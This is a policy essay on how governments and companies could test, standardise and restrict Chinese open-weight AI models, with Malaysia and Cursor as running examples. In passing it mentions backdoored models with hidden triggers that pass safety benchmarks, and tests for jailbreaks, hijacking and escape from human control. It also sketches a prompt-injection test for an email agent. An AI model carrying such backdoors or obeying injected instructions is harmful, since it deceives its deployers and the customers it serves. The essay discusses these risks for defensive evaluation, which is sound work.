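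The CNAS proposal would still have helped Cursor's customers. CAISI has published no assessment of Kimi K2.5, the model on which Composer 2 is built. Under the proposed rule, a result would probably have been available within days of K2.5's release, and anyone who later learned that Composer 2 was built on K2.5 could have looked up the result. The proposal would have been less useful to Airbnb. CNAS counts 32 models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from half a billion to 235 billion parameters, and a rapid test of the largest would reveal little about a small one that a company had retrained for customer support.

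War on the Rocks points out that a model with a hidden trigger can still pass the leading safety benchmarks. This is a serious objection to treating a quick pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker objection to publishing the result. CNAS in effect replies that a preliminary result is better than none while companies are already adopting the model. That seems right, provided CAISI says what it did not test and updates the result later.

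CNAS estimates the cost at $10–20 million a year. Remler later wrote that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. Both sums are much smaller than the $5 billion Congress set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

### Standards for hosts, followed by selective bans

Remler proposes using the test results to write standards. NIST, which houses CAISI, would define how to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, check it for backdoors, and measure its alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. It would also set acceptable levels of risk. NIST cannot make such standards binding itself, but its guidelines often become contract terms. Defence contractors, for example, now have to follow its rules for protecting sensitive government information.

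Remler wants cloud providers to be among the first to apply the standards. He says a major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model only once, when Microsoft announced that it would host R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, though any of the three companies may have run private tests.

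CNAS proposes guidelines under which hosts would publish their test results before offering a Chinese model. Airbnb has publicly defended its use of Chinese models by pointing to its approved American hosts. Under the guidelines, it would have some evidence about how a model behaves, as well as where its data is held, but it would still need to test its own customised versions.

A host may also have to negotiate with the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that offers the model as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Remler worries that customers might never see the terms. But the negotiation would give a large American host a chance to ask for Moonshot's test results and a promise to report serious flaws, which nobody gets by downloading the weights.

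The last step is restriction. The Commerce Department has powers over foreign technology that could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. Remler describes two precedents:

- In June 2024 the department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, however well the software worked.
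- In January 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles when the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

The Kaspersky approach would make the tests almost irrelevant, since a developer could not escape a ban by making a safer model. The tests could matter more under the approach used for vehicles, because their results could determine which models and uses the rule covers.

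Remler says no Chinese model would come close to passing his standards. On security, this claim is too broad, because GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks, though it did worse on misuse. Chinese models are also likely to fail the test for ideological alignment whatever their other qualities, because Chinese law requires developers to control political content. Separate scores for security and politics would be more useful to a Malaysian operator than a single verdict.

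A rival proposal would let Chinese models into the American market on the same terms as American ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* favours tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Under the proposed Great American AI Act, CAISI would run a network of approved auditors to do this testing. Equal treatment would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate before release, when testing can do the most good.

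Any review scheme has to deal with models that fail after their weights are public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective without a ban on dangerous models that fail them, but acknowledges that someone must then find a way to restrict access to the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Cloud hosts and large download platforms are the obvious candidates. A rule for hosts could protect many ordinary users, but it would not stop a criminal who already has the file.

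Remler also wants to slow Chinese developers through tighter chip controls and sanctions. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to Mint. Such measures might delay the next dangerous model, but they make no provision for testing the current one. They could even reduce testing if Chinese laboratories are right that a chip shortage limits how much they can do.

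### Duties for companies that deploy a model

Only the deployer, or a tester it hires, can examine the system that customers will use. The deployer would have to disclose the base model, test the system before use, and agree on contract terms for updates and incidents.

Financial regulators have already proposed or adopted rules that address many of these gaps. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the risk of each one, test it before use and manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover help during incidents and, for important functions, the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

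A telecom regulator such as Malaysia's MCMC could adopt similar rules. Before U Mobile let an agent answer customers' emails, it would have to hide instructions in several hundred test emails and count how often the agent followed them. Even if the agent passed 300 of these tests without a failure, its true failure rate on such attacks could be as high as about 1 percent, so U Mobile would also need to limit how many accounts the agent could open. U Mobile's contract with OpenAI could require OpenAI to give notice before changing the model and to report any incident that affected U Mobile's customers.

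With disclosure, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Remler considers such labels meaningless without public evaluations for context. A buyer could learn little about safety from a label alone, but labels would still be useful if somebody later found a flaw in Kimi, because every company with a product built on it would know to check.

Weights that are free to download usually come without a negotiated contract, so the deployer would have to do more itself, such as recording exactly which file it tested, watching for reports of new flaws and testing again after each round of retraining. It would also need to check that the file itself is safe. War on the Rocks cites security researchers who had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Scanners and secure file formats can deal with much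 of this problem.

Cost is the main difficulty. A small company is unlikely to employ a safety tester, and it might respond to a strict rule by ignoring it or turning to a large supplier. The duties could instead depend on what the system can do, as Malaysia's planned AI bill seems to intend. A shop's chatbot with no access to customer accounts might need only a public test of its base model and a few hours of checks.

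### Shared testing by several governments

Many countries will never have the staff to test every important model, so they would benefit from sharing the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They mainly exchange methods for testing models. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested two Western open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili.

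Remler proposes expanding this cooperation into regular joint assessments of Chinese models by close partners, possibly including India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. He argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss joint results as American protectionism. CNAS recommends monthly meetings between the State Department and a core group of allies. Malaysia, Egypt and Thailand are not on Remler's list, although companies and officials there are among those deciding whether to buy Chinese AI.

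Countries outside the network could still use its results if their regulators agreed to recognise them. For example, Malaysia could accept a Singaporean test of an open-weight model, especially if the test included Malay, and focus its own effort on the finished service. Recognition works best for unmodified weights, because anyone can check that their file matches the one tested. The Singaporean test would not replace a test of U Mobile's agent, which would have its own permissions and customer data.

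In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might be based in Shanghai. He presented it partly as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. The proposal was mainly about access to AI and the coordination of rules, and did not commit members to testing each other's models. China could add testing, since it already reviews public AI services before launch and could extend that review to safety risks.

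Cooperation between the United States and China would be the most valuable form of shared testing and the hardest to arrange. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) calls the governance of open-weight models an unusually promising subject for cooperation, provided both sides act in good faith. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that in each country the people who know how to test models often lack the authority to act on the results. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for either model evaluation or release decisions. A June 2026 executive order began an evaluation process for cyber risks, but foreign buyers will learn little from it because it is classified.

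Governments have reason to keep some test questions and dangerous findings secret. They could still share methods and overall scores, as the United States and Britain did with Kimi K3. A test by a wider group might be slower, but it would be more persuasive to a government that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing.

### American alternatives

The US government also wants to win customers over. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The published terms of US offers in Malaysia and Egypt do not include a safety test of the models that would run on the equipment.

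Security measures in a package might protect the weights from theft or the servers from intruders, but they do not show how a model responds to a dangerous request. An American supplier may offer better published tests, which is an advantage, but the operator would still have to test its own service. It would also have to do so with a cheaper model from any country. A buyer that pays less has more money for testing, but is not obliged to spend it that way.

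The House committees' main proposal on competition is a national initiative for American open-weight models. Uren thinks it the best idea in their report, because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as hoped. The initiative would combine four things:

- public computing power;
- shared facilities for evaluating models;
- lawful access to American frontier models for training;
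- guaranteed demand from government purchasing.

Only the second item would directly produce safety tests. The third would in effect allow distillation, with the same risk of losing the original model's safeguards, so the initiative would need to test each resulting model before release. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby fiercely against the third item.

US developers may find it hard to catch up with Chinese developers on open-weight models. Companies including Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab already publish open weights, but Uren judges their models worse than the Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how openness and low prices bring Chinese developers more users, which helps them improve their models and attract still more. Competition could still help safety indirectly. If Airbnb could choose between two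 equally good open-weight models, it could pick the one with better safety-test results, which would give developers a reason to publish those results.

### What the adopting countries need

US proposals treat Chinese supply as the problem, but many buyers in other countries worry about depending on either China or the United States. Two examples from Malaysia suggest this concern. YTL AI Labs is interested in open models, and MCMC, the communications regulator, insists on designing the country's cloud itself.

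CNAS gives a good reason to worry about dependence on China even when the weights are free. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but a government ministry cannot easily do so once it has retrained a model on national data, taught its staff to use it and built its procurement around it. The same would be true of an American model. In its introduction to a Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, the magazine Wenhua Zongheng notes that the United States restricted software and information services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and presents the report's security warnings as a way to lobby for suppressing China. CNAS invites that suspicion by describing its testing proposals as a complement to efforts to degrade China's AI ecosystem, although its motives do not make the tests less useful.

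Cost and language also favour Chinese open weights. Alibaba says Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, and AI Singapore used a Qwen3 model as the base for one version of its Southeast Asian model. A government that banned Chinese models would have to pay for a replacement that worked as well in its own languages. It would also have to retest the services built on the banned models.

Malaysia's AI safety institute was still under development in late November 2026, so it is unlikely to have enough testers to assess every Chinese release, let alone within 72 hours. It could start by repeating published hijacking and refusal tests in Malay on the model chosen for the state cloud. This would take far fewer specialists than designing new tests. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking differed sharply between Chinese and English, so results in Malay could differ from both.
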